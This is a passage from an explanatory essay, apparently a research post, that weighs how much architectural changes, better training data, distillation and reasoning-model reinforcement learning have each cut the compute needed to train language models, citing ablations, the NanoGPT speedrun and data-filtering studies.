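Some of the most valuable changes to the transformer save hardly any training FLOP. One group reduces the memory that attention needs. A transformer runs many copies of attention, called heads, in parallel. While it writes an answer, it stores the keys and values of every earlier token for every head. In a hypothetical model with 32 layers, 32 heads, 128 numbers in each key and value, and two bytes per number, the stored keys and values take about half a megabyte per token. A text of 100,000 tokens would need 52 gigabytes, which is most of the memory of a large chip.

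In multi-query attention, which dates from 2019, all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. That would cut the 52 gigabytes to 1.6. In the original experiments, the time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, a 12-fold speed-up, while training took almost the same time as before. The model's predictions got slightly worse. Developers recovered most of that loss with two other designs. In grouped-query attention, small groups of heads share keys and values. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek uses, stores the keys and values in compressed form.

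All of these have a compute-equivalent gain of about 1x in training FLOP, which understates their value. Byrnes thinks that methods for handling long texts are probably very important, because without them memory demands would push utilization close to zero, but he says he has no idea how to quantify their effect. Gaining the ability to read a whole codebase, for example, would hardly change a model's training loss on short texts.

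Lower precision makes each operation faster. Developers used to train with 32 bits for each number, later moved to 16, and now do part of the work with 8. On chips designed for it, halving the number of bits roughly doubles the peak speed F and halves the memory needed, while the number of operations stays the same. Byrnes points out that the halving has to end at one bit. Going from 16 bits to one takes four halvings, so the gain could not exceed 16x even if each one doubled the speed, and a model would probably lose accuracy long before reaching one bit. The gain also depends on new chips, so a study that counts it as software progress may count it again as better hardware.

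The last group of changes concerns kernels, the small programs that carry out each calculation on the chip. FlashAttention is the best-known example. The ordinary attention kernel builds a table comparing every token with every other token, writes it to the chip's large, slow memory, then reads it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit in a small, fast memory, and gets the same result. It makes attention 2 to 4 times faster. A whole training run gains less, because attention is only part of the work. If attention takes 40% of the time and becomes three times faster, the run gets 1.36 times faster. Even if attention took no time at all, the run would be only 1.67 times faster.

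### Testing the changes on small models

*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Josephson and his colleagues, tested several of these changes. As a baseline, they trained models with an old GPT-2 design at two sizes for 50,000 steps each. For each change, they divided 50,000 by the number of steps the modified model needed to reach the baseline's final loss. If the modified model never reached that loss, they compared the two models at the lowest loss it did reach.

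| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization (rescaling the numbers inside each layer) | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding of positions | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| All three together | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | 0.52x | 0.96x |

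FlashAttention saved time, as expected. The smaller model trained 1.3 times faster and the larger one 1.5 times faster, with almost no change in the number of steps.

The paper classes the first three changes as useful at every scale, and Josephson quotes the combined 3.5x gain in his newsletter. But the combined gain was only 1.8x in a model about twice the size. If it kept shrinking at that rate, little would remain at the scale of a modern training run, though two model sizes are too few to tell whether it would. Layer normalization is also already standard in current models, so they couldn't gain by adding it.

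The two changes to attention made the small model worse and left the larger one about even with the baseline, which fits the idea that they help at larger scales. But the published numbers for sparse attention are inconsistent. The larger model with sparse attention finished with a loss of 3.42, against the baseline's 3.54, so it must have reached the baseline's loss early, and its gain should be above 1x, not the published 0.96x.

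The paper's frontier example is DeepSeek-V3, whose full training took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed 30.8 million on better chips and performed about the same or worse. The paper uses this factor of 11 as the upper end of its estimate of 7x to 11x for mixtures of experts. The comparison can't isolate their effect, because the two models also differed in training data, numerical precision and attention. However, Llama uses all 405 billion parameters for each token and DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion, which is also a factor of 11. If the two trained on similar amounts of text, the mixture of experts would reduce FLOP by about as much as the whole reduction in chip-hours. The other changes would then have contributed by making a network with so few active parameters good enough.

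### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that has run since May 2024, provides the cleanest record of small improvements. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as fast as they can. The model may use at most about 124 million parameters for each token, as many as the smallest version of GPT-2 from 2019. Every record-setting run comes with its code and training curve. Because the data, model size and target are fixed, better text or a bigger budget can't explain the gains.

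By early 2026, contestants had cut the training time roughly 30-fold. They started from an ordinary GPT-2-style model, so less than two years of records drew on seven years of ideas. Spread over 2019 to 2026, the gain in FLOP efficiency is about 1.6x a year. Architectural changes contributed most, and the great majority of records beat the previous one only slightly.

Nearly all of the gain came from doing fewer operations. Faster code and lower precision contributed only about 1.1x over the whole contest. The starting code was already well optimized in 2024, so the 1.1x figure understates what such work achieved in earlier years. The FLOP figures are rough because AI models estimated them from the contestants' logs.

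Contestants have a strong incentive to find tricks that work only for this model and target. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said some of the innovations are unlikely to work in larger models. A learning rate tuned for exactly 124 million parameters is an obvious example. Training curves for a 1.5-billion-parameter model show gains almost as large as in the small model, which is reassuring, but a frontier run uses millions of times more compute than the contest. One contestant gained 9% in 2024 just by installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software that runs the training.

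The gains per record may be shrinking. A commenter on Byrnes's essay found that they got smaller after about the twelfth record, once contestants had adopted Muon and a faster form of attention. The yearly rate of improvement also depends on how many people take part, so smaller gains per record don't show that the contest is running out of ideas.

### Byrnes's tally and the replies to it

Byrnes reaches his total of under 10x since 2018 by multiplying estimates for individual improvements, leaving out the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. He gives mixtures of experts 2x, or perhaps 3x because DeepSeek's version has refinements that earlier ones lacked. In ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, five other changes, including rotary encoding, gave less than 1.5x combined. Byrnes allows another 2x for everything they didn't test, such as Muon. The product is 3 × 1.5 × 2, or 9x.

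Byrnes cannot reconcile this with Amodei's 4x a year, which would compound to about 16,000x over seven years. Even on a more generous reading, he thinks Amodei's description of large, medium and small multipliers implies at least 3,000x in that time. He suspects that much of the difference is double counting. Suppose a company trains at 60% utilization, buys more chips and falls to 40% because the chips have to communicate more, then improves its code and gets back to 60%. Its staff might record a 1.5x multiplier. Utilization ends where it started and the company has more compute, so anyone who multiplies the 1.5x by the growth in compute counts the same improvement twice.

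Commenters fairly objected to the seven-year calculation because Amodei was guessing the rate in 2025 and didn't claim that it had always been 4x. Byrnes doubts that progress could be much faster now than in 2020, when there were more easy improvements to find. One commenter replied that Amodei might point to the growing number of researchers and to help from AI itself, but only slightly supported the first reason and probably rejected the second.

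Other replies concerned what the tally leaves out. One of the researchers who ran the ablations confirmed that Muon and multi-head latent attention are important but were outside the scope of the study, which was meant to explain progress up to 2023. Another reader argued that experiments on tiny models could miss gains that appear only at scale, which would make Byrnes's figure too low. Byrnes conceded only that the accounting by Gundlach and colleagues probably contains minor inaccuracies.

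The tenfold gain on HellaSwag that the commenter offered as a counterexample can't show algorithms improving over time, because the more efficient model was the older one. Gopher, which DeepMind trained in 2021, reached the same scores as two families of models from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes attributes this to DeepMind having better text, including about 20 times as much from books. That explanation seems at least as likely as a secret method.

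Ant Group's results are a bigger problem for the tally. If a mixture of experts gives a 7x gain rather than 3x at 10²² FLOP, the product becomes 21x, or nearly 1.5x a year since 2018. Byrnes's figure therefore looks too low for large training runs, though correcting it this way would not bring it up to Amodei's.

### How long a tenfold gain takes

At Byrnes's rate of about 1.3x a year, small improvements take eight years to add up to 10x. They take about six with the higher value for mixtures of experts, and just under five at the speedrun's 1.6x. These estimates cover pretraining loss with the data held fixed, and the speedrun's applies to very small models. Better data and post-training would bring the 10x sooner, which is one possible explanation for the faster rates that people measure from released models.

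Ordinary engineering has already delivered roughly a tenfold gain since 2018, though a single idea, the mixture of experts, may account for more than half of it on a logarithmic scale. Researchers proposed the idea in 1991, but it became useful only after years of work on routing and on spreading experts across many chips. A laboratory that already trains sparse models can't get that gain again, and the Amazon results suggest that hardware limits how much sparser the models can usefully become. Another tenfold gain made up entirely of improvements of 1.1x to 1.4x would take between 7 and 24 of them, even if none overlapped.

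## Training data

Developers can also change the training data without changing the network. In small models, better training text seems to have saved more compute since 2019 than the published changes to the transformer and its training method.

Researchers measure this gain by training the same network on old and new text. They usually have to compare the models by benchmark scores rather than loss, because a model's loss is lowest on the kind of text it has read. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained on FineWeb, a broad collection of web pages, with models trained on FineWeb-Edu, the most educational part of it. The FineWeb models were better at predicting Reddit posts and the FineWeb-Edu models were better at predicting Wikipedia, so which text is better depends on what the model is for.

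### Turning web pages into training text

Most public training sets start with Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that has been growing since 2007. An extraction program separates the text of each page from menus and other clutter. Other programs remove duplicates and obvious junk, a classifier scores the remaining pages, and developers decide how much text to take from each source.

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much several of these steps contribute. Its experiments kept the network and training recipe fixed for each model size and changed only the training text. The table shows average scores on 22 tests, where 0 means random guessing and 100 is perfect.

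| Change to the text | Model size (parameters) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better extraction program | 1.4 billion | 20.7 | 24.1 |
| Filtering with a classifier | 1.4 billion | 27.5 | 30.2 |
| Better examples for training the classifier | 6.9 billion | 37.5 | 41.0 |
| Keeping the top 10% of pages instead of the top 20% | 6.9 billion | 38.7 | 41.0 |
| Adding Wikipedia, books and other sources to the filtered pages | 1.4 billion | 31.1 | 29.9 |

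The classifier that worked best is very simple:

score(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · v(d)))

The classifier learns a list of numbers for each word and each pair of neighbouring words. To score a document, it averages these lists and applies a list of weights to the result. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, and the other half were examples of the kind of text they wanted, which were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Choosing pages with this classifier worked better than asking a language model whether each page was helpful. Human judgements of quality were of little use for choosing training text.

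The final collection contains 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the 240 trillion in the raw pool. Adding Wikipedia and books had improved weaker collections but made this one worse. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes a more successful mixture of FineWeb-Edu, which gave better scores on school subjects, and the collection by Li and colleagues, which gave better scores on everyday common sense. A mixture with 60% FineWeb-Edu nearly matched pure FineWeb-Edu on the school subjects.

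### How much compute filtering saves

Li and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 280 billion tokens of their filtered text. It scored 48.9 on the 22 tests and 51% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 2 7B, a model of about the same size, scored 49.2 and 46% after training on 2 trillion tokens. Li and colleagues' training run used 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, about a seventh of the compute used for Llama 2 7B.

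They also compared their text with FineWeb-Edu, released the same month, using an identical training recipe. Their model did better after 140 billion tokens than the FineWeb-Edu model did after 280 billion, so choosing the better of two carefully filtered collections cut the tokens needed by more than half. Leaked test questions probably don't explain the scores, since removing pages that overlapped with MMLU and HellaSwag didn't lower them.

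The paper's best-known figure, 6.6x less compute than Llama 3 8B for similar performance, is less convincing. Llama 3 scored slightly higher, and Meta had trained it on 15 trillion tokens, far more than is compute-efficient for a model of that size. Some of the 6.6x therefore comes from Meta's decision to use extra compute on a small model.

FineWeb-Edu is the closest thing here to a single large discovery. Penedo and colleagues had a large Llama 3 model rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings and kept only pages it rated 3 or higher, which reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens. The next best public collection needed about 300 billion tokens to reach the same score, roughly eight times as many.

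This gain applies to one test, at a score not far above the 25% expected from guessing. It also excludes the compute used for filtering. Running the classifier on all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 chip-hours. If the chips sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they used 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 22 times what the small model used to reach 33.6%. The filtering compute hardly matters for a developer who reuses the text in many large training runs.

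It is uncertain how well these results carry over to bigger runs. Li and colleagues found that datasets ranked in much the same order at different model sizes, with a correlation of 0.84 between results for the smallest models (412 million parameters) and those with 6.9 billion. But *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu did better than FineWeb on HellaSwag after 8 billion tokens of training and worse after 380 billion.

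Wang and colleagues also found a way to test text using less compute. They took a model with 1 billion parameters that had nearly finished training, trained it on 10 billion more tokens, 30% of them from the candidate text, and measured how much the model improved. This took 110 chip-hours, compared with 1,200 to train a model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They used such tests to choose the examples for their classifier, so their filter favours text resembling material that had improved a model.

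### Seven recipes and seven collections

The most direct comparison of data with algorithms is an experiment Patel and Han published on Dwarkesh Patel's blog in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model from the research institute Ai2. The collections range from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for.

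They trained models with five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and varied model size at each budget to find the best balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Every model used the same tokenizer and maximum text length. They scored the models on OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0x over the six years (1.51x a year), and better recipes gave 3.7x (1.24x a year). On a logarithmic scale, better text accounts for about two thirds of the sum of the two gains.

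A training run of 10¹⁹ FLOP is very small. By the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, it trains a model with about 300 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, which takes one modern chip about seven hours. OpenWebText is large enough for that, so the 12.0x gain comes mostly from the quality of the text. A frontier run would use up OpenWebText almost immediately, but an experiment this small can't measure the value of having thousands of times more text.

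### Why the two gains don't multiply

If the gains from data and recipes multiplied, updating both would give 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44x. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57x a year, which compounds to about 15x over six years, with a range of 11x to 20x for one standard deviation. The product is almost three times the measured gain.

This seems to conflict with another of their results. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and text at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted a simple equation:

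score = average + effect of recipe + effect of text

The equation explains 88% of the variance in scores, and Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. But the compute savings from the two don't necessarily multiply, even if their gains in test points add up.

Suppose an old model scores 32 points with 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, 34 with 10¹⁸ and 36 with 10¹⁹, so each further point takes more compute. An improvement that adds 2 points at every budget lets the model reach 36 with 10¹⁸ FLOP, a gain of 10x. A second improvement, also worth 2 points, gives the same 10x on its own. With both, the model reaches 36 at 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, where the old one scored 32. The joint gain is about 33x instead of 100x, even though the points add. The savings multiply only if every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

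The real curves may have a different shape, and the recipes and text may improve some of the same things. The unexplained 12% includes both noise and any such interactions, which are hard to separate because each of the 49 combinations had only one training run. The equation could also fit most of the grid well but be wrong about the combination that matters here, the newest recipe with the newest text.

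If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination, the 2025 recipe would give only a further 1.25x gain to someone who already had the 2025 text, while the text would give a gain of about 4x to someone who already had the recipe. A Shapley decomposition, which averages over the two orders of adoption, attributes about 72% of the joint gain to data.

### How far the result generalizes

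Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on models mattered little. They think its main contribution was making large training runs possible, by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP captures almost none of that benefit, and none of the benefit from changes that make a model cheaper to run, such as grouped-query attention.

They also think filtering may help large models less. A small model has little capacity, so developers must choose its training text carefully, while a large one can also learn from a lot of mediocre text. A very strict filter may leave so little text that a large run has to repeat it dozens of times, and they say this works worse than using more text of lower average quality.

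The choice of test probably also exaggerates the gains from data. Penedo and colleagues selected FineWeb's filters partly by their effect on HellaSwag, ARC (a set of school science questions) and MMLU, so the recent collections had in effect been tuned for the kind of test found in OLMES. Models trained on the Pile, a large EleutherAI collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, scored worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. This is probably because such material helps little with everyday English questions, and a coding test could have reversed the order.

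Tuning of the recipes was also limited, so Patel and Han expect the uncertainty in the 3.7x to be larger than their error bars. Their joint rate of 1.57x a year is about half the 3x that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models. Patel and Han attribute the difference partly to gains that appear only at larger scale.

Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment yet. One reader replied that the models should have been compared by perplexity, a measure derived from loss. That would have had a worse problem, because the result would depend on whose text was used.

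### Whether better data is an algorithm

The argument that data explains most progress is older than this experiment. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge bases it mainly on experience in the field and admits that he presents little detailed evidence. His best example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 with nearly the same architecture and training setup. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on much more text, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks.

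Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores during the twentieth century. Models improve on the tests because developers now prepare them for what the tests measure. He expects Llama 2 would still know more about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests. He makes exceptions for reinforcement learning and for a late stage of pretraining on selected text, although he notes that both depend heavily on data. He also thinks algorithms have recently begun to contribute more.

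The Qwen3 example is suggestive, but it mixes the effect of better data with the effect of more data. Training a model of a given size on more text takes more compute, so that part of the improvement is not an efficiency gain. Millidge proposed the cleaner test of training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran a small version of this test, and the result supports him.

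Hans Gundlach, who led the comparison of transformers with LSTMs, agrees only in part. He looked at Andrej Karpathy's attempts to reproduce GPT-2 with FineWeb-Edu. Karpathy matched the HellaSwag scores of the largest GPT-2 with about a third of the training tokens, and those of the smallest with about a tenth. But OpenAI had probably trained on the same text around ten times and divided its compute poorly between model size and amount of training text. Gundlach guesses that higher quality alone gave a 2x to 4x gain for a fixed amount of text, and that how developers use data matters more.

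Patel and Han's experiment avoids most of those mistakes, since they looked for the best model size in every case and had little need to repeat text. They still found a 12.0x gain from data. Data quality therefore seems to matter more than Gundlach supposed, at least for small models on tests that the filters suit. Gundlach himself finds Millidge's view more plausible for specialized benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

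Gundlach and colleagues' earlier accounting, in which the transformer explains most of the progress up to 2023, is consistent with this because it measures loss on a fixed kind of text, while the data gains are in benchmark scores. Someone who cares about benchmarks should give data more weight than those experiments do.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects to the label. In podcast remarks quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat*, he says the step from OpenWebText to FineWeb is "better described as an algorithmic improvement", because researchers can find such filters by running experiments on chips, without paying experts. By his definition, much of the 12.0x is algorithmic progress. The distinction affects forecasts because AI systems that automate research could test filters quickly, while collecting new knowledge from people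 would still take time.

Greenblatt also guesses that today's methods could use GPT-3's compute to train a model somewhat better than GPT-4. If GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, as was typical between generations, software has improved by 100x in about six years, or a little over 2x a year. This estimate rests on a guess and covers all software progress.

### Synthetic text and distillation

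Developers can also use one model to write or select text for another. In distillation, the smaller model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that a larger model (the teacher) gives to every possible next token, by minimizing this loss:

−Σ p_teacher(token) · ln p_student(token)

Ordinary text contains only the word that came next. If the teacher model gives "dog" a probability of 60%, "cat" 30% and "horse" 5%, the student model learns from all three numbers, so it learns more from each token. The student can also train on text that the teacher has written.

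Anson Ho of Epoch AI points to DistilBERT, a distilled model that kept 97% of the performance of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, with 3% of the training compute. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 33x, but it excludes the compute used to train BERT, the teacher. If BERT took 100 units of compute and DistilBERT took 3, a developer who starts with nothing needs 103. If the developer trains 50 students from the same teacher, each uses 5 units, including its share of BERT's compute, and the gain is 20x. A study that counts only the student's own training compute will attribute to the student's recipe a gain that also depended on the teacher's compute.

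A student model that only imitates its teacher can't advance the frontier of AI capability. It can surpass the teacher's usual performance if it is trained on answers the teacher produced by reasoning for longer, or on only the correct answers from many attempts at a problem. The extra ability then comes from the additional computation and from checking the answers. Imitation only lets the student reproduce that ability with less computation.

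Byrnes, who wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argued that distillation keeps improving small models as long as the best models improve, because a better teacher makes a better student of the same size. For example, one developer might distill an older Claude model into 100 billion parameters, and another might reach the same scores by distilling a newer Claude into 40 billion. He thinks this is the main reason the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability has been falling about 3x a year. He was replying to a commenter on the essay who argued that distillation should give only one large gain.

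Synthetic text doesn't have to come from a stronger model. According to another commenter on the essay, the developers of Kimi K2 had a language model rephrase existing text on mathematics and general knowledge, which worked better than repeating the originals. But Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that purely synthetic text often does worse than a mixture that includes human writing. Patel and Han tested neither distillation nor synthetic text as a method, so their 12.0x figure doesn't measure the gain from either.

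### Paying experts

Filtering can only find knowledge that is already on the web. Laboratories pay experts to demonstrate skills that people rarely write down. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Millidge estimated in 2025 that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large laboratories. This was still far less than the laboratories spent on compute.

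The amount spent on expert data is evidence that it improves products, but doesn't show how much additional compute it is equivalent to. A model that has never seen how a banker builds a spreadsheet may not learn to do it even with ten times the compute. The compute-equivalent gain from a few thousand demonstrations could therefore be enormous on that task and close to 1x on everything else. Greenblatt doubts that experts explain much of the improvement in pretraining data, and attributes most of that improvement to better filtering. This is consistent with the large gains in public datasets, whose makers used hardly any paid expertise.

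### GPT-2 for $73

Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project for training a language model cheaply, combines most of these improvements. Its model matches GPT-2 on the 22 tests that Li and colleagues used. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours, which cost $43,000 at about $8 per device per hour. Karpathy trained nanochat on eight Nvidia H100 chips in three hours for $73, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years.

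Byrnes guesses at how this divides up:

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x |
| Optimization for the hardware | 2.5x |
| Better data | 8x |
| Product | 600x |

He offers this only as a check that his account of progress is plausible, and he has not tested the individual factors. The hardware figure comes from a trend in which computation per dollar improves 30% a year, which over seven years gives a factor of about 6 (1.3⁷). The other factors are round numbers that give the right product.

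Even the hardware figure depends on which number format is used for the H100. The TPU devices offered 420 trillion operations a second for $8 an hour. A rented H100 cost about $3.44 an hour in 2024 and offers roughly 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, or 1,980 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Operations per dollar therefore improved by 5.5x or 11x. If hardware accounted for 11x and Byrnes's other two guesses were unchanged, only 4.4x would be left for data.

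The "data" factor probably also includes some gains from using data better, since OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text so many times. Byrnes's guesses for algorithms and data multiply to 40x, or 1.7x a year, which is close to Patel and Han's joint rate of 1.57x. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though both comparisons use small models and similar tests.

### How long data can keep improving

Gains from filtering web text are likely to shrink. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of what Meta used to train Llama 3 8B, so a training run of that length would have to repeat them about twelve times. Developers of large models can't keep making filters stricter without running short of text. They could find better filters that keep the same amount of text, but all of these methods select from much the same web pages.

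Forethought describes a further limit it calls the "human-quality ceiling". Filtering, rephrasing and expert demonstrations all bring training data closer to the best work people can do. To go further, AI systems would have to produce better examples than any that exist, by thinking for longer or by practising on tasks whose answers a program can check. Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, and thinks it would slow progress without stopping it. It concedes that data has already come close to the ceiling in many areas, perhaps without any slowdown, which would suggest that the effect is small.

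Better selection of web text therefore seems unlikely to give frontier models another 12x gain, and it probably never gave them that much. Synthetic text and expert work have more room to improve models, especially at skills that are rare on the web, but the gains will probably be specific to those skills. The 12.0x gain in small models came from six years of better extraction, filters and examples, so it is little evidence that a single discovery about data could bring a tenfold gain.

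## Reinforcement learning and test-time compute

Reasoning models are a stronger candidate for a tenfold discovery than any dataset. They work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train them to do this by reinforcement learning, and the models then use much more computation on every question. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, and it did far better at mathematics and science than GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on.

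### How a model learns to reason

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model practises on problems whose answers a program can verify, such as a maths problem with a known result or code that must pass tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical version that uses about 53,000 maths problems. Each round has four steps:

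1. The training program picks 48 problems, and the model writes 16 attempts at each. An attempt can contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning, followed by a solution.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward r, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program compares each attempt with the others at the same problem: advantage = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r).
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

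Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method only works if the model already succeeds sometimes, which is why developers start from a pretrained one.

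Nobody has to show the model how to reason. The checker evaluates only the answer, so a right answer earns credit for the whole attempt, including any useless steps. Over many rounds, habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result or trying another approach, become more common. These habits make the reasoning longer. Khatri and colleagues had to interrupt overlong attempts by inserting a sentence telling the model that its time was up.

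Reinforcement learning gives a model very little feedback, with only one reward for thousands of tokens. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that it provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as next-token prediction does. But at first, a small amount of reinforcement learning produced large gains. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

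### Longer reasoning and more attempts

Once a model can reason, its users can get better answers by letting it reason for longer. According to Ord, OpenAI's launch chart for o1 shows the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rising from about 20% to about 80% as test-time compute increased 100-fold. He finds that a rise of this size is common on tests that need a lot of reasoning, though some models level off below 80%.

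Users can also ask for several attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is:

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 5%, the chance that at least one attempt is right is 56% with 16 attempts and 99.4% with 100. The extra attempts help only if there is a way to tell which one is right. A program can run 100 versions of a piece of code and keep the one that passes the tests, but a person has to read 100 essays to choose the best.

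### A gain of about 10x on some tests

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9x. They repeated this on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME, and also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, treating the newer model as the older one with added reasoning training. The estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the models' training compute.

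The method could understate the gain. OpenAI's larger models were also newer, so some of the improvement along the curve came from better methods rather than more compute. The curve therefore underestimates the compute needed to match o1.

The gain also varies with the test. With a large budget for reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, while most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Reasoning barely helped models write fiction or guess where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning helps most on tasks whose answers a program can check, because those tasks are easier to train on. Benchmarks consist mostly of such tasks, so the collection probably overstates how broadly reasoning helps in ordinary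 work.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in about 7,000 models and model versions from 2022 to 2026. The study estimated the highest score that models could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits estimated from older models still held for newer ones, but in mathematics the limit kept rising.

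Part of the tenfold gain comes from longer answers rather than better training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could measure the two effects separately. They found that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, which is about 3.2x each if the total is 10x, since the gains multiply. Even the share from training includes some extra computation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. The tenfold saving in training compute therefore came with answers that were roughly 20 to 60 times longer.

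Ho and Berg say that reasoning was plausibly a bigger innovation than the transformer on these benchmarks. That comparison means little unless it specifies the amount of compute, because the transformer's advantage over older networks seems to grow with compute.

Gains of this size were already common in post-training. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated that single techniques, such as letting a model use tools, writing better prompts or choosing the best of several answers, gave gains of roughly 5x to 30x on the tests that suited them. Reasoning helps on many more tests than most of these techniques did, and that is a better reason to call it a breakthrough than the tenfold gain.

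### The acceleration of 2024

If reasoning was that important, overall progress should have sped up when it arrived, and it did on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rises by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration at 90%, and finds that progress in METR's data accelerated by 40% in October 2024. METR is a research nonprofit that measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* (2026) reports that three of four measures sped up, "seemingly driven by reasoning models".

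The timing fits poorly, since o1-preview came out five months after April 2024. A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, similarly objects that the faster trend in METR's data seems to begin in February or March 2024, and that several models on that trend don't reason before answering. But Epoch AI dates the change in the same benchmark to October, so the dates are too uncertain to rule out reasoning as the cause. The scores from before 2023, which help set the slower trend, are also unreliable.

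Separating reasoning models from other models gives better evidence. Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen more than twice as fast as the scores of models without reasoning. This suggests that reasoning accounts for most of the faster pace. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of reasoning, though, because laboratories have put much of their effort into reasoning models and might otherwise have improved the others faster.

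A single tenfold gain can't explain the whole acceleration, because it would raise the scores once and then leave them growing at the old rate. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has instead kept rising in a straight line, so either the benefit from reasoning kept growing or something else improved as well. Growing investment is a likely explanation, since OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning in o3 as in o1. Another LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. Epoch AI's index hasn't shown that slowdown yet.

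### Exchanging training for thinking

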